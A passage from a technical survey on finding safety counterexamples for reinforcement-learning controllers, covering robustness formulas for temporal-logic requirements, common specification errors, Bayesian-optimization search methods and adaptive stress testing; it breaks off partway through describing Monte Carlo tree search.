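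Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini avoid combining the numbers for different parts of the formula. Their search tries to lower the value of one part at a time and records how far each part's value has fallen relative to its own earlier values. It treats the choice of part as a multi-armed bandit problem, favoring parts whose values have fallen most by this measure. Changing units made almost no difference in their experiments. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe ForeSee as a tool that computes numbers for selected parts and treats the rest as true or false. Ghosh and colleagues also keep the parts separate, fitting a statistical model to each.

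### A sum where a maximum belongs

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta show how easily a translation goes wrong. In *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021), which is mainly about retraining controllers on the failures found, their example is a lunar lander that must not tilt near the ground: below 5 m, its angle must be at least −0.5. The correct value is

max(height − 5, angle + 0.5).

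They minimize the sum of the two terms instead of their maximum, and take a negative sum to mean a violation. At height 1 and angle 0 the rule holds, and the correct value is max(−4, 0.5) = 0.5, but the sum is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5. An upright lander on the ground gets −4.5, so a perfect landing counts as a violation.

The rule is broken only when both terms are negative. The larger of the two terms matches this, because it is negative exactly when both are. Their sum can be negative when only one is, which would indicate a violation even though the rule holds.

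Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta rescale the variables when they combine terms like this, which helps with the scale problem but doesn't eliminate false alarms. Dividing each term by the width of the range they assume (10 for height and 1 for angle) corrects the case above, since −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. But at height 1 and angle −0.4, the rule still holds and the rescaled sum is −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. Other positive factors only change which cases produce false alarms. The sum never misses a real violation, because two negative terms always add up to a negative number. Replaying each reported failure and checking it against the correct formula would therefore remove the false alarms, though a search that stops at its first negative value may stop at one of them.

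An average works for "or" if negative values are first set to zero, as Koll and colleagues do. For the lander at height 1 and angle 0, this gives (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, which is correctly positive. Every violation gives exactly 0, so the number can't rank violations. Koll and colleagues accept this because their search stops at the first failure. They tried it on 12 requirements for four simulated vehicles, with 100 searches each, and found no statistically significant difference in how often the search succeeded.

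### Missing thresholds and reversed conditions

Ghosh and colleagues require their reaching arm either to reach its goal or not to rotate unnecessarily. They print the value as max(μ₁, μ₂), where μ₁ is the smallest distance between the arm and the goal and μ₂ is the total rotation. A distance is never negative, so this maximum can't be negative either, and no counterexample could exist. Yet they report worst values of about −0.13. The test must have used thresholds that the printed formula leaves out, presumably something like

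max(d₀ − distance, r₀ − rotation),

with d₀ the distance that counts as reaching the goal and r₀ the permitted rotation. The minus signs matter too, since getting closer to the goal should raise the value. Without d₀ and r₀, a reader of the paper can't tell what counted as a failure. Their mountain-car requirement has the same gap, because one of its printed terms is the time taken to reach the goal.

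A single wrong logic word can make a requirement impossible to violate. In their results, Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta list a lander test that requires "angle > −1 or angle < 1" near the ground. Every number satisfies that, so "or" must have been meant as "and". Their list also requires the cart-pole's angle to be greater than 0.2, which an upright pole fails. These errors may well be only in the printed table and not in their code.

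People who know the notation make such errors as well. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked users with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalize this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One user answered

eventually[0,30] (if speed > 100 then always[0,20] speed > 100).

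No car can violate this requirement. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment, so the implication is true. If the speed stays above 100 throughout, the "then" part is true at time 0. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would have given the intended meaning.

Language models now do much of this translation well, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they often reversed the if-then in one of its test requirements. For the quadcopter, the reversed rule would be "if height is below 3 m, then the battery is below 30 percent". This rule wrongly flags a quadcopter that hovers at 2 m with a full battery and misses the real violation at battery 0.2 and height 3.5.

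Asking a colleague to read the formula is an unreliable check. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) had 62 people judge whether given formulas guaranteed that a robot team would win a simple game of capture the flag. They chose the correct answer from three options 45 percent of the time on average. They tended to approve formulas, and were wrong more often than right when a formula allowed the team to lose. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better but were often overconfident. In a follow-up with a different training method, Hurley et al. (2024, *STL*) measured 65 percent accuracy, but the training had no significant effect.

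### Flat regions

Even a correct formula may not guide the search toward a violation. Suppose a car must stay out of third gear, and the tester writes this as "gear ≤ 2.5". In second gear the value is 0.5, whether the engine is idling or about to shift up. Small changes to the throttle leave it at 0.5 until the car shifts into third, when it drops to −0.5. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found such plateaus in the gear requirements of a standard transmission benchmark, and some of those requirements were among the hardest to falsify.

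Learned controllers have the same problem with collision flags, contact sensors and any other signal that takes only a few values. The best remedy is to use a continuous quantity that changes as the event approaches, such as the gap to the obstacle instead of the collision flag, or the difference between the current engine speed and the speed at which the gearbox shifts. If the substitute doesn't reach zero exactly when the event happens, the tester can still use it to guide the search and use the original formula for the verdict.

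The minimum and maximum cause a milder form of the problem, because they pass on a single reading. A trajectory that comes within 0.3 of the limit once has the same value as one that stays within 0.3 of it for the whole run. The value also has kinks where the deciding moment or signal switches, which is awkward for methods that follow slopes. One smooth replacement for the minimum of n margins a₁, …, aₙ is

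−(1/k) × ln(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₙ)),

where a larger k brings it closer to the true minimum. Every margin now has some influence. But the result can lie below the true minimum by as much as ln(n)/k, which is 0.46 for 100 readings and k = 10. A trajectory whose 100 margins are all 0.3 would get −0.16 and look like a failure. The matching formula for the maximum errs upward and can hide a real one. It is fine to steer by a smooth value, but the exact minimum and maximum should decide whether a run counts as a counterexample.

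Another option is to average over the run. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) used a value that accounts for every part of a violation, across all signals and the whole run, while the usual value depends only on the single worst point. On a car with limits on both engine speed and road speed, minimizing the averaged value led to more severe violations than minimizing the usual one. Each evaluation took 0.41 milliseconds instead of 0.34, a negligible difference next to the time most simulations take. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) adds averaged versions of "eventually" and "until". The ordinary value of "reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds" depends only on the top speed in those 10 seconds, so two cars with the same top speed score the same even if one reaches 80 km/h at once and the other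 barely makes the deadline. An average over the 10 seconds can distinguish them.

### Why low reward is a poor substitute

Every reinforcement learning task already gives each run a total reward, but a run can score low without violating the safety requirement. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta use total reward to test a controller that must swing a pendulum upright. Their requirement is that the pendulum not swing round twice, but they test whether the reward is above −300. In the standard version of this task, each step subtracts the square of the angle from upright, plus small penalties for speed and effort. A pendulum that hangs straight down for 31 of its 200 steps therefore loses about 306 points and fails the test without having swung at all.

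The opposite error, where a run earns a high reward but is unsafe, is more dangerous. In the lander experiments, some runs earned more than 200 points and still broke the safety requirement, because the lander touched down smoothly but too far from the flags. Total reward is a sum over the whole run, so good steps can offset a bad one. Raising the penalty for the bad step only changes how much reward is needed to offset it. An "always" requirement is instead scored by its minimum over the run, so one violation is enough to make the score negative.

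### Checking the formula before the search

The easiest check is to make up a few short trajectories, decide by hand which are safe, and compare those judgments with the computed numbers. For an "if … then" rule, the trajectories should cover all four combinations of its two conditions being true or false. The table shows this check for the quadcopter, using the correct formula, the reversed one and a sum like the lander's.

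| Battery | Height | Rule | Correct maximum | Reversed if-then | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 m | holds | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 10 m | holds | 0.6 | 7.0 | −6.4 |
| 0.2 | 2 m | holds | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 m | broken | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

The reversed formula is wrong in two rows, and the sum is wrong in one. A tester who tried only the low-battery cases would have accepted the sum.

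Time limits need their own examples, such as a violation just inside the window, one just outside it, and one that lasts a single step. The run must also be long enough to cover the full requirement. Dokhanchi and colleagues discuss "always[0,30] (if speed > 100 then always[0,40] engine speed > 4000)", which needs a 70-second run because the two windows add up. Under the rules that Koll and colleagues use, "always" has the value +∞ over a window with no readings. If a simulator stops at a crash before the window opens, the crash can therefore be scored as a perfect pass. A violation can also be missed if the log leaves out the final state.

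A rule with a trigger also passes when the trigger never occurs. If the quadcopter starts with a full battery and each run lasts one minute, the battery may never drop below 30 percent, in which case even a thousand passes provide no evidence about low-battery flight. Dokhanchi and colleagues detect such runs by automatically checking whether the trigger occurs in the trajectory. Before any simulation, their tool also checks whether the formula is always true, can never be true, or contains parts that have no effect. The test record should include the share of runs in which the trigger occurred alongside the robustness values.

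These checks can't find a requirement that nobody wrote down. The lander rule limits tilt in only one direction. If the lander can also lean the other way, the rule should be max(height − 5, 0.5 − |angle|). A quadcopter that loses power at 20 percent battery and falls to the ground satisfies its rule with a comfortable value of 3, because its height is zero. Watching some of the runs that pass with the highest values is a practical way to find such gaps. If one looks unsafe, the specification needs another clause.

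## Searching over fixed conditions with Bayesian optimization

When the uncertainty set is a box of environment parameters, each simulated run takes a short list of numbers, w, and returns one robustness value, ρ(w). Random testing ignores earlier values when it draws the next w, whereas Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all of them and uses the model's predictions to choose the next w.

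The extra work is worthwhile when simulations are slow. According to *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* (Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos, 2021), a single run of a complex system can take minutes to hours. Fitting the model then takes negligible time by comparison. A cart-pole run, however, takes a fraction of a second, so a tester could do many random runs in the time it takes to choose one test with Bayesian optimization.

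### One round of the search

The search has five steps:

1. Run a few tests spread over W, for example at random.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the robustness values. For any untried w, it gives a predicted value m(w) and a standard deviation σ(w), which says how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Find the w with the lowest plausible value, which is the prediction minus a multiple of the standard deviation.
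4. Simulate that w and compute its true robustness value.
5. Stop if the value is negative. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The predictions depend on a kernel, k(w, w′), which states how closely the robustness values at two points are likely to agree. A common choice is

k(w, w′) = v × exp(−‖w − w′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

Here v is the variance of the values before any test, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two points can be before a result at one of them says little about the other. Suppose the tester has run n tests. Let y be the list of their robustness values, K the n-by-n table of kernel values between the tested points, and k(w) the list of kernel values between w and each tested point. The predictions are then

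m(w) = k(w)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(w) = k(w, w) − k(w)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(w),

where s² is the variance of any noise in the measured values and I is the identity matrix. Far from all tests, m(w) returns to zero, which both Ghosh and colleagues and Shahrooei and colleagues use as the starting prediction. In falsification, zero is also the border between passing and failing, so the model starts by treating every condition as equally likely to pass or fail.

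For example, suppose a robot arm may carry a load of 0 to 3 kg, with v = 1, ℓ = 1 kg and no noise. Two tests have given robustness values of 0.8 at 0 kg and 0.2 at 2 kg. The kernel value between these two loads is e⁻² = 0.135, and a load of 1 kg has a kernel value of e^(−0.5) = 0.607 with each of them. The formulas then give, for 1 kg,

m = 0.607 × (0.8 + 0.2) / 1.135 = 0.53

σ² = 1 − 2 × 0.607² / 1.135 = 0.35, so σ = 0.59.

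The table compares this load with two others, using a multiple of 2.

| Load | Prediction m | Standard deviation σ | m − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.53 | 0.59 | −0.65 |
| 2.5 kg | 0.12 | 0.46 | −0.81 |
| 3 kg | 0.07 | 0.79 | −1.52 |

The lowest bound is at 3 kg, so the next run uses that load. Suppose it returns 0.5. After the update, the lowest bound is −0.70, at about 1.1 kg, so the search tests there next. It does this even though the lowest value so far was at 2 kg, because the tests at 2 and 3 kg leave little uncertainty about nearby loads, while the wide gap between 0 and 2 kg could still contain a failure.

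Finding the lowest bound is also an optimization problem, but it requires only the fitted model and no simulation. Ghosh and colleagues suggest running an ordinary downhill search from many random starting points and keeping the lowest result.

Other rules for choosing the next test use the same predictions. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new test would undercut the lowest value so far, counting a result that does not undercut it as zero. If that lowest value is b, the expected improvement at w is

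(b − m) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (b − m)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. After the first two tests of the robot arm, it is 0.39 at 3 kg and 0.11 at 1 kg, so this rule would also have chosen 3 kg. Another rule, entropy search, picks the test that should most reduce the uncertainty about where the minimum lies. This can be more than a tester needs, because any negative value is a counterexample, whether or not it is the lowest.

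### A separate model for each part of the formula

A Gaussian process with a kernel like the one above models the function as smooth, but the minima and maxima in a robustness value create kinks. Ghosh and colleagues avoid fitting a model across these kinks by giving each comparison in the formula its own Gaussian process and applying the minimum and maximum afterwards.

They write the formula as a tree. The comparisons are its leaves, and every branching point is a minimum or a maximum. For the mountain car, the requirement has the form max(μ₁, min(μ₂, μ₃)), so the tree has three leaves. One simulation gives the margins of all three, so the extra models require no extra runs. For each leaf i, the method computes a lower bound

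lᵢ(w) = mᵢ(w) − √β × σᵢ(w),

where √β is the multiple of the standard deviation. It then puts these bounds in place of the margins and tests the w that minimizes the result:

next w = the w in W that minimizes T(l₁(w), …, l_q(w)),

where T stands for the tree's minima and maxima. Lowering one input of a minimum or maximum can never raise the output. Therefore, if each lᵢ is below the true margin, the combined number is below the true robustness value. Under strong assumptions about how smooth the margins are, a combined bound above zero over all of W even certifies safety with high probability.

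The reaching arm must either reach its goal or avoid unnecessary rotation. Suppose that at an untried w, the model of the reaching margin predicts 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the model of the rotation margin predicts 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Subtracting two standard deviations gives lower bounds of −0.03 and −0.10. Their maximum is −0.03, so a failure at this w is plausible. If the rotation margin's standard deviation were only 0.05, its lower bound, and therefore the maximum, would be 0.20. There would then be little reason to test this w, however badly the arm might miss its goal.

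To see how much the separation helps, Ghosh and colleagues minimized

max(sin w + 0.65, cos w + 0.65) for w between 0 and 10.

The minimum is about −0.057, at w ≈ 3.93, where the two curves cross and the maximum has a kink. The function is negative only between about 3.85 and 4.00, or 1.6 percent of the range. Each search began with five random tests and then chose 50 more, and the team repeated the experiment 15 times with different starting tests. With separate models for the sine and the cosine, the search settled on the minimum after about 5 choices in all 15 repeats. With a single model of the maximum, it took more than 35 choices, and in 5 of the 15 repeats it never found the minimum. In one of these failures, the true curve lay outside the single model's 95 percent confidence band, and the search settled on a point with a positive value, so a tester would have reported that the system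 passed.

This function suits the method very well because the sine and cosine are smooth and all the difficulty comes from the maximum. In a real specification, some of the leaves have kinks themselves. For example, the closest distance between the arm and its goal is a minimum over time, so it has a kink wherever a different moment becomes the closest.

The method is also hard to apply to rules that combine signals at each moment. For the quadcopter from the previous section, the robustness value is the minimum over time of max(battery − 0.3, 3 − height). This value cannot be computed from the lowest battery level and the greatest height, since the two may occur at different times. The tester must either give every time step its own pair of models, 200 models for 100 steps, or treat the whole rule as a single leaf and accept the kinks in its robustness value.

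### Results on the arm, the mountain car and the braking car

Ghosh and colleagues then compared separate models, a single model and random testing on two benchmark tasks with trained controllers. They gave each method 200 tests and repeated each comparison 10 times.

The controller for the reaching arm was trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO). Using separate models consistently found more counterexamples than using a single model. Random testing did worst, finding none in three of the repeats. The lowest robustness value averaged −0.1283 with separate models and −0.1212 with a single model, a difference of only 6 percent, but it varied much less across repeats with separate models, with a standard deviation of 0.0006 compared with 0.0042.

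The results were clearer for the mountain car. The team trained one controller with PPO and another with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. For both controllers, separate models found far more counterexamples than the alternatives. A single model found fewer than random testing for the PPO controller and about as many for the DDPG controller. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the single model fitted the robustness value so badly that its suggestions were worse than random draws. One likely reason is that the formula combines very different quantities (the time taken to reach the goal, the distance from the start and the speed), so the value changes abruptly when a different quantity determines it.

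For the PPO controller, the lowest value averaged −0.5435 with separate models and −0.3902 with a single model. The paper prints −0.04379 for random testing, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that random testing beat the single model. A value of −0.4379 would fit, so the printed number may have a misplaced decimal point.

Their third experiment, the braking car with 100 uncertain sensor readings, has a much larger W but no trained controller. The car starts at position 0 with a speed of 3 m/s, and a simple linear rule sets its acceleration from its speed and its distance to the reported position of the obstacle. Each method ran 250 tests, again repeated 10 times. Bayesian optimization over all 100 readings found the most collisions, and random testing found the fewest. Random embedding, which searches a space with fewer dimensions and maps each point to a full set of 100 readings,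 found fewer collisions the more it compressed the space.

The lowest value averaged −0.0138 with Bayesian optimization and −0.0067 with random testing. Both are slight collisions, and a much worse one was probably possible. A linear rule of this kind stops the car at the position the sensor reports. If every reading is 0.5 too far, the largest error allowed, and the run is long enough for the car to settle, the car stops about 0.5 past the front of the obstacle, some 36 times the average distance with Bayesian optimization. A few tests would have found this collision if the tester had described the sensor error by an offset and a jitter size, so the description of the uncertainty mattered more here than the choice of search method.

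### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Engineers often have both a fast, rough simulator and a slow, accurate one. A 2019 conference talk, *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization*, presented a Bayesian optimizer that draws on simpler, faster models of the system. Shahrooei and colleagues applied this approach to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, using both kinds of simulator in a single search.

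They assume a linear link between the robustness values from the two simulators:

ρ_high(w) = η × ρ_low(w) + gap(w).

The constant η, which the method estimates from the data, measures how strongly the accurate value follows the rough one. The gap is a separate Gaussian process that models the rest of the accurate value. A rough run at w therefore reduces the uncertainty about the accurate value at w. For example, if η = 1 and the variance is 1 for the rough value and 0.2 for the gap, the accurate value has a variance of 1.2 before any test. A noise-free rough run at w reduces this to 0.2, and only an accurate run can remove the rest.

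The search chooses the next w and the simulator together. For each combination, it computes how much the run should reduce uncertainty about where the minimum is, as in entropy search, and divides this by the computation the run requires. Shahrooei and colleagues assumed that an accurate run takes five times as much computation as a rough one, so the search chooses a rough run over an accurate one whenever the rough run should provide more than a fifth as much information.

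The experiments use rough simulators made in two ways, by adding random noise to the simulator's state or by rounding the state to two decimal places. Neither change makes a run faster, so the 5-to-1 ratio is hypothetical. The experiments test whether the method divides its runs sensibly between the simulators, but they don't show that it saves computing time.

Even with the assumed difference in compute between the simulators, the savings were modest. The search used about 10 to 20 percent fewer accurate runs than ordinary Bayesian optimization on cart-pole, 12 to 24 percent fewer on mountain car and 20 to 23 percent fewer on lunar lander. If each run saved was replaced by a run on a simulator that needs a fifth of the compute, total compute fell by 8 to 19 percent.

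The table gives the lowest robustness value that each method found, averaged over 10 experiments. Each cart-pole search had 25 tests, and each lander search had 35.

| System | Both simulators (noise) | Both simulators (rounding) | Accurate simulator only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | −0.0535 | −0.0535 | −0.0514 | −0.0418 |
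| Lunar lander | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

On cart-pole, random search came within about 4 percent of the best result. That box contains so many failures that nearly any method finds them, so the benchmark is little help in comparing search methods. Random search fell 22 percent short on mountain car and 47 percent short on the lander, where guidance clearly helped. On the lander, however, using the rough simulators made the search worse. Ordinary Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator found the worst failures, and the search that used the noisy simulator reached only about two-thirds of that result.

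#### Measured costs and a third simulator

The same team addressed the assumed costs in a longer study. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, added three driving tasks and a simulator of medium accuracy. They also replaced the 5-to-1 assumption with a formula:

cost ratio = (time of an accurate run / time of a rough run) × similarity of the two trajectories.

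The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two trajectories, each treated as one long list of numbers. The times and similarities are averages over ten runs. Multiplying by similarity gives a rough simulator a lower "cost" the more closely it matches the accurate one. This "cost" therefore combines computing time with similarity, so the reported reductions are not reductions in hours.

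Each search had 200 tests. The table gives the reduction in cost per confirmed counterexample compared with Bayesian optimization on the accurate simulator alone. The range in the last column covers the versions with two and three simulators.

| System | Parameters | Cost ratio, accurate to rough | Share of accurate runs, two simulators | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6 | 20.8 | 23% | 32–50% |
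| Lunar lander | 4 | 4.5 | 27% | 65–69% |
| Highway driving | 9 | 14.5 | 11% | 18–26% |
| Merging | 9 | 2.6 | 8% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 5 | 27.2 | 13% | 61–70% |

These reductions are much larger than the earlier ones, but they come partly from finding fewer failures. In the highway task, an average run with two simulators took about 17 percent as much computation as a run with only the accurate one, while the computation per confirmed counterexample fell by only 26 percent. The search must therefore have confirmed less than a quarter as many failures per run. Many of the counterexamples it found on the rough simulator disappeared when the team repeated them on the accurate one. On the lander, the simulators agreed well, and the same calculation gives about a quarter more confirmed failures per run than with the accurate simulator alone.

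A third simulator did not reliably help. The versions with two and three simulators differed most in the merging results. The text attributes the 3 percent reduction to the version with two, but the run counts suggest that it belongs to the version with three, which used the accurate simulator for half of all runs, compared with 8 percent for the version with two. The discussion also says that the version with three required more computation.

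The rough simulators differ from the accurate one in ways that would worry a tester. The rough cart-pole uses a push force of 10 instead of 20, so it simulates a different machine rather than the same one less precisely. Its runs also last 150 steps instead of 450, so they miss every fall after step 150.

The study also includes two other forms of Bayesian optimization, TuRBO and πBO, which *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) had already applied to falsification. TuRBO limits the search to a small box around the best point so far. It doubles the box's size after a series of improvements and halves it after a series of failures to improve. πBO multiplies each candidate's usual score by a tester's prior estimate of where failures lie, and this estimate loses influence as results accumulate. Shahrooei and colleagues used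 an estimate that favors the edges of W, much like the human judgment about corners that worked well for Lin and colleagues.

With the same number of tests, TuRBO found the most confirmed counterexamples on cart-pole, highway driving and merging, and πBO found the most on the lander. Mixing simulators lowered the cost per counterexample in all but one case. In highway driving, TuRBO also had a lower cost per counterexample than the version with three simulators. Unfortunately, the study did not include random search, which did well on the earlier cart-pole.

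### Several requirements in one search

A controller usually has to meet several requirements, and running a separate search for each one repeats time-consuming simulations. The tester can instead join the requirements with "and" and check them all in one search. The joint robustness value is then the minimum of the individual values, so a requirement whose values are on a smaller numerical scale can mask the others.

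Mathesen and colleagues call this masking and counter it by fitting a separate Gaussian process to each requirement. Their method, minBO, computes each requirement's expected improvement over the lowest value that any requirement has reached, then tests the w with the highest expected improvement. In a one-dimensional illustration with three requirements and four completed tests, a single model of the minimum would test w = 0.4 next, while the separate models lead to w = 0.67, close to the true minimum at 0.72.

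minBO is nearly the same method as the formula tree. When the formula joins all the requirements with a single "and", Ghosh and colleagues' rule selects the smallest lower bound across all requirements and all values of w. minBO differs mainly in using expected improvement instead of the lower bound, and it does not handle "or" between requirements.

Mathesen and colleagues compared minBO with ordinary Bayesian optimization on two engineered control systems, running 50 repeats with up to 300 simulations per search. On the autopilot that keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground, minBO found a counterexample in all 50 repeats, after about 16 simulations on average. Ordinary Bayesian optimization succeeded in 38 repeats, averaging about 24 simulations when it did. The requirements cover the aircraft's altitude and angles, and the small numbers for the angles masked the altitude. On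 an automatic transmission with three similar speed requirements, the two methods performed about the same, with minBO succeeding in 48 repeats after about 69 simulations and ordinary Bayesian optimization in 49 after about 66.

The newest method of this kind is conjunctive Bayesian optimization, or conBO, which Surdeep Chotaliya, Tanmay Khandait and Giulia Pedrielli published in 2026. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, conBO tests all of a system's requirements together and exploits the dependencies between them. Such dependencies exist in one of the competition benchmarks that Khandait and colleagues list, where five cars drive in a line and each of the four gaps between them must stay above 7.5 for 50 seconds. Each of the three middle cars borders two gaps, so observing one gap during a run also provides information about the gap next to it.

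When a system has only one requirement, conBO is the same as ordinary Bayesian optimization. The tool Ψ-TaLiRo used a version of conBO as its search method in the 2025 falsification competition. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list the best 2025 tool for each of 21 requirements. FReaK, which searches a learned model of the system, is best on 20 of them, and Ψ-TaLiRo is best on none. Nineteen of the 21 belong to systems with several requirements, the case conBO is designed for.

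A counterexample to a joint requirement violates at least one of the individual requirements, but the others may still hold. If the tester needs a verdict on each requirement, the search should drop the violated ones and continue. If each requirement has its own model, no earlier runs need to be repeated, because they already produced a margin for every remaining requirement.

### Conditions that defeat the search

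**Many parameters.** Ramezani and colleagues consider standard Bayesian optimization poorly suited to falsification problems with many dimensions, and a short calculation shows why. If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the length scale is 1, two random points in six dimensions are typically about 1 apart. Their kernel value is then 0.61 (with v = 1), so the result at one point helps considerably in predicting the result at the other. In 100 dimensions, two random points are typically about 4 apart, and the kernel value is 0.0002. The model is then about equally uncertain about almost every untried point, so it provides little guidance for the search.

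The search space for the braking car had 100 dimensions, and the search still beat random testing. That system is unusually simple, though, because any reading that is too high pushes the car toward the obstacle. TuRBO makes searching in many dimensions easier by fitting its model only near the best point found so far, but it can then spend a long time in one part of W.

A mountain car that only just fails to reach the top rolls back and has to swing through the valley again, so a tiny change in engine power can add many steps to its arrival time. A smooth model spreads this jump over the surrounding points and mispredicts on both sides of it. The formula tree does not help, because the jump is inside a leaf. In their later study, Shahrooei and colleagues acknowledge that robustness values are not continuous and therefore list the linear link between simulators as a limitation.

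Plateaus, such as those caused by gear numbers, can instead make the search cover W evenly. If every test returns 0.5, the predictions are nearly the same everywhere near the tests, so the search picks the point with the largest standard deviation. This takes more computation than a grid, and a failure in a small region is no easier to find this way than by random testing.

**A poor kernel.** Suppose the length scale in the robot arm example is 4 kg instead of 1 kg. After the same two tests, the model still predicts about 0.5 at 1 kg, but the standard deviation is only 0.04, so the lowest plausible value rises from −0.65 to 0.43. The search then gives 1 kg low priority, even if the arm drops every load of that weight. If the length scale is too short, each test gives almost no information about nearby conditions, and the search again just fills the space.

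Software usually estimates the length scale from the test results, but a few results rarely determine it well. The parameters' units can also distort the estimate. In the mountain-car box, the goal position has a range of 0.2 and the engine power a range of 0.002. If both kept their original units and shared one length scale, the model would treat engine power as almost constant. The tester can avoid this by scaling each parameter to the same range or giving each its own length scale.

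Two checks can expose a bad kernel. The tester can remove each past result in turn, predict it from the others, and count how often the true value lies within two standard deviations of the prediction. If much less than 95 percent of the values do, the model's standard deviations are too small. The tester can also reserve part of the simulation budget, perhaps a fifth, for random tests. A random failure at a point where the model's lower bound was well above zero shows that the bound cannot be trusted. The random tests also provide a baseline that the search should outperform.

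Because the search minimizes the robustness value, once it finds a negative value it stays near that point as long as the model predicts even lower values there. It may report 100 counterexamples that are all small variations of one fault and miss a different fault elsewhere in W. The counterexample counts in Ghosh et al. and Shahrooei et al. therefore don't show how many distinct faults each method found. Ghosh et al. leave the search for whole failing regions to future work.

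If the aim is only to refute the safety claim, the search can stop at the first counterexample, and the number of simulations needed to find it is the fairest way to compare methods. If the aim is to find as many different faults as possible, the tester can exclude a small box around each counterexample from W and continue searching. The search will keep finding the same fault if the box is too small and may miss another fault if it is too large. Restarting from new random tests avoids having to choose a box size but discards the information from earlier runs about the rest of W.

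## Building a failing run piece by piece

A gust of wind or a sensor error can change at every step of a run, so the tester has to find a whole sequence of disturbances rather than a short list of numbers. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a gust either blows or does not at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. A simulator that completed a million runs per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to try them all.

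A method that fixes the whole sequence in advance also wastes information, because it uses only the one robustness value computed at the end. A tester who watches the run can see after 60 steps that the pole is leaning left and that only pushes to the left are now worth trying. Choosing disturbances during the run can also reduce simulation time. All sequences that begin with the same 60 disturbances share their first 60 steps, so a simulator that can save its state has to compute those steps only once.

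### Rewarding likely failures

In adaptive stress testing (AST), a second agent, the adversary, chooses the disturbances. The trained controller stays fixed and is part of the adversary's environment, like the physics. At each step t, the adversary observes the simulator's state sₜ and picks a disturbance wₜ. The controller then responds, and the simulator computes the next state.

The tester also supplies p(w | s), the probability of each disturbance in each state. AST looks for the most probable failure, which means it tries to

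maximize p(w₁ | s₁) × p(w₂ | s₂) × … × p(w_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so AST turns this product into a sum of logarithms. The adversary's rewards are:

- at each step, log p(wₜ | sₜ), which is near zero for a likely disturbance and very negative for an unlikely one
- at the end of a failing run, a fixed reward of zero or more
- at the end of a passing run, −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing

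Corso and colleagues write nearly the same scheme as an objective to minimize, but they print log p where it should be −log p. Minimizing the printed formula would favor the least likely failures.

For example, suppose a drone starts 3 m from a wall and hovers for three seconds. In each second, the air is calm with probability 0.7, a light gust pushes the drone 1 m toward the wall with probability 0.25, or a strong gust pushes it 2 m with probability 0.05. In a calm second, the controller moves the drone 1 m away from the wall, up to the original 3 m. The table gives the adversary's total reward for five runs, where hitting the wall gives a reward of zero and d is the closest distance to the wall in meters.

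| Wind | Result | Probability | Total reward | Total reward with 10 × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm, calm, calm | stays 3 m away | 0.343 | −4.07 | −31.07 |
| calm, light, light | comes within 1 m | 0.044 | −4.13 | −13.13 |
| light, light, light | hits the wall | 0.0156 | −4.16 | −4.16 |
| strong, light | hits the wall | 0.0125 | −4.38 | −4.38 |
| strong, strong | hits the wall | 0.0025 | −5.99 | −5.99 |

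All three collisions are counterexamples, so plain falsification would accept any of them. With the miss distance multiplied by 10, the adversary gets the highest reward from three light gusts, which is the most probable failure. With the miss distance in plain meters, it gets the highest reward from doing nothing, because the high probability of three calm seconds outweighs the penalty for missing. The penalty therefore has to be large compared with the logarithms, which add up over a long run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) avoids the problem in its aircraft example by making the penalty for a run without a failure infinite. However, all passing runs then score equally badly, so the reward no longer guides the search toward a failure.

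The failure probability, summed over all the sequences that end at the wall, is 6.7 percent. The most probable of these sequences, three light gusts, accounts for less than a quarter of that total.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Testers usually solve this problem in one of two ways. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance. It repeats four steps:

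1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow promising disturbances until the path reaches the edge of the tree. A common rule picks the disturbance with the highest Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is its average total reward so far, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has visited the current point, and c sets how much to favor rarely tried options.
2. **Expansion.** Add a new disturbance there.
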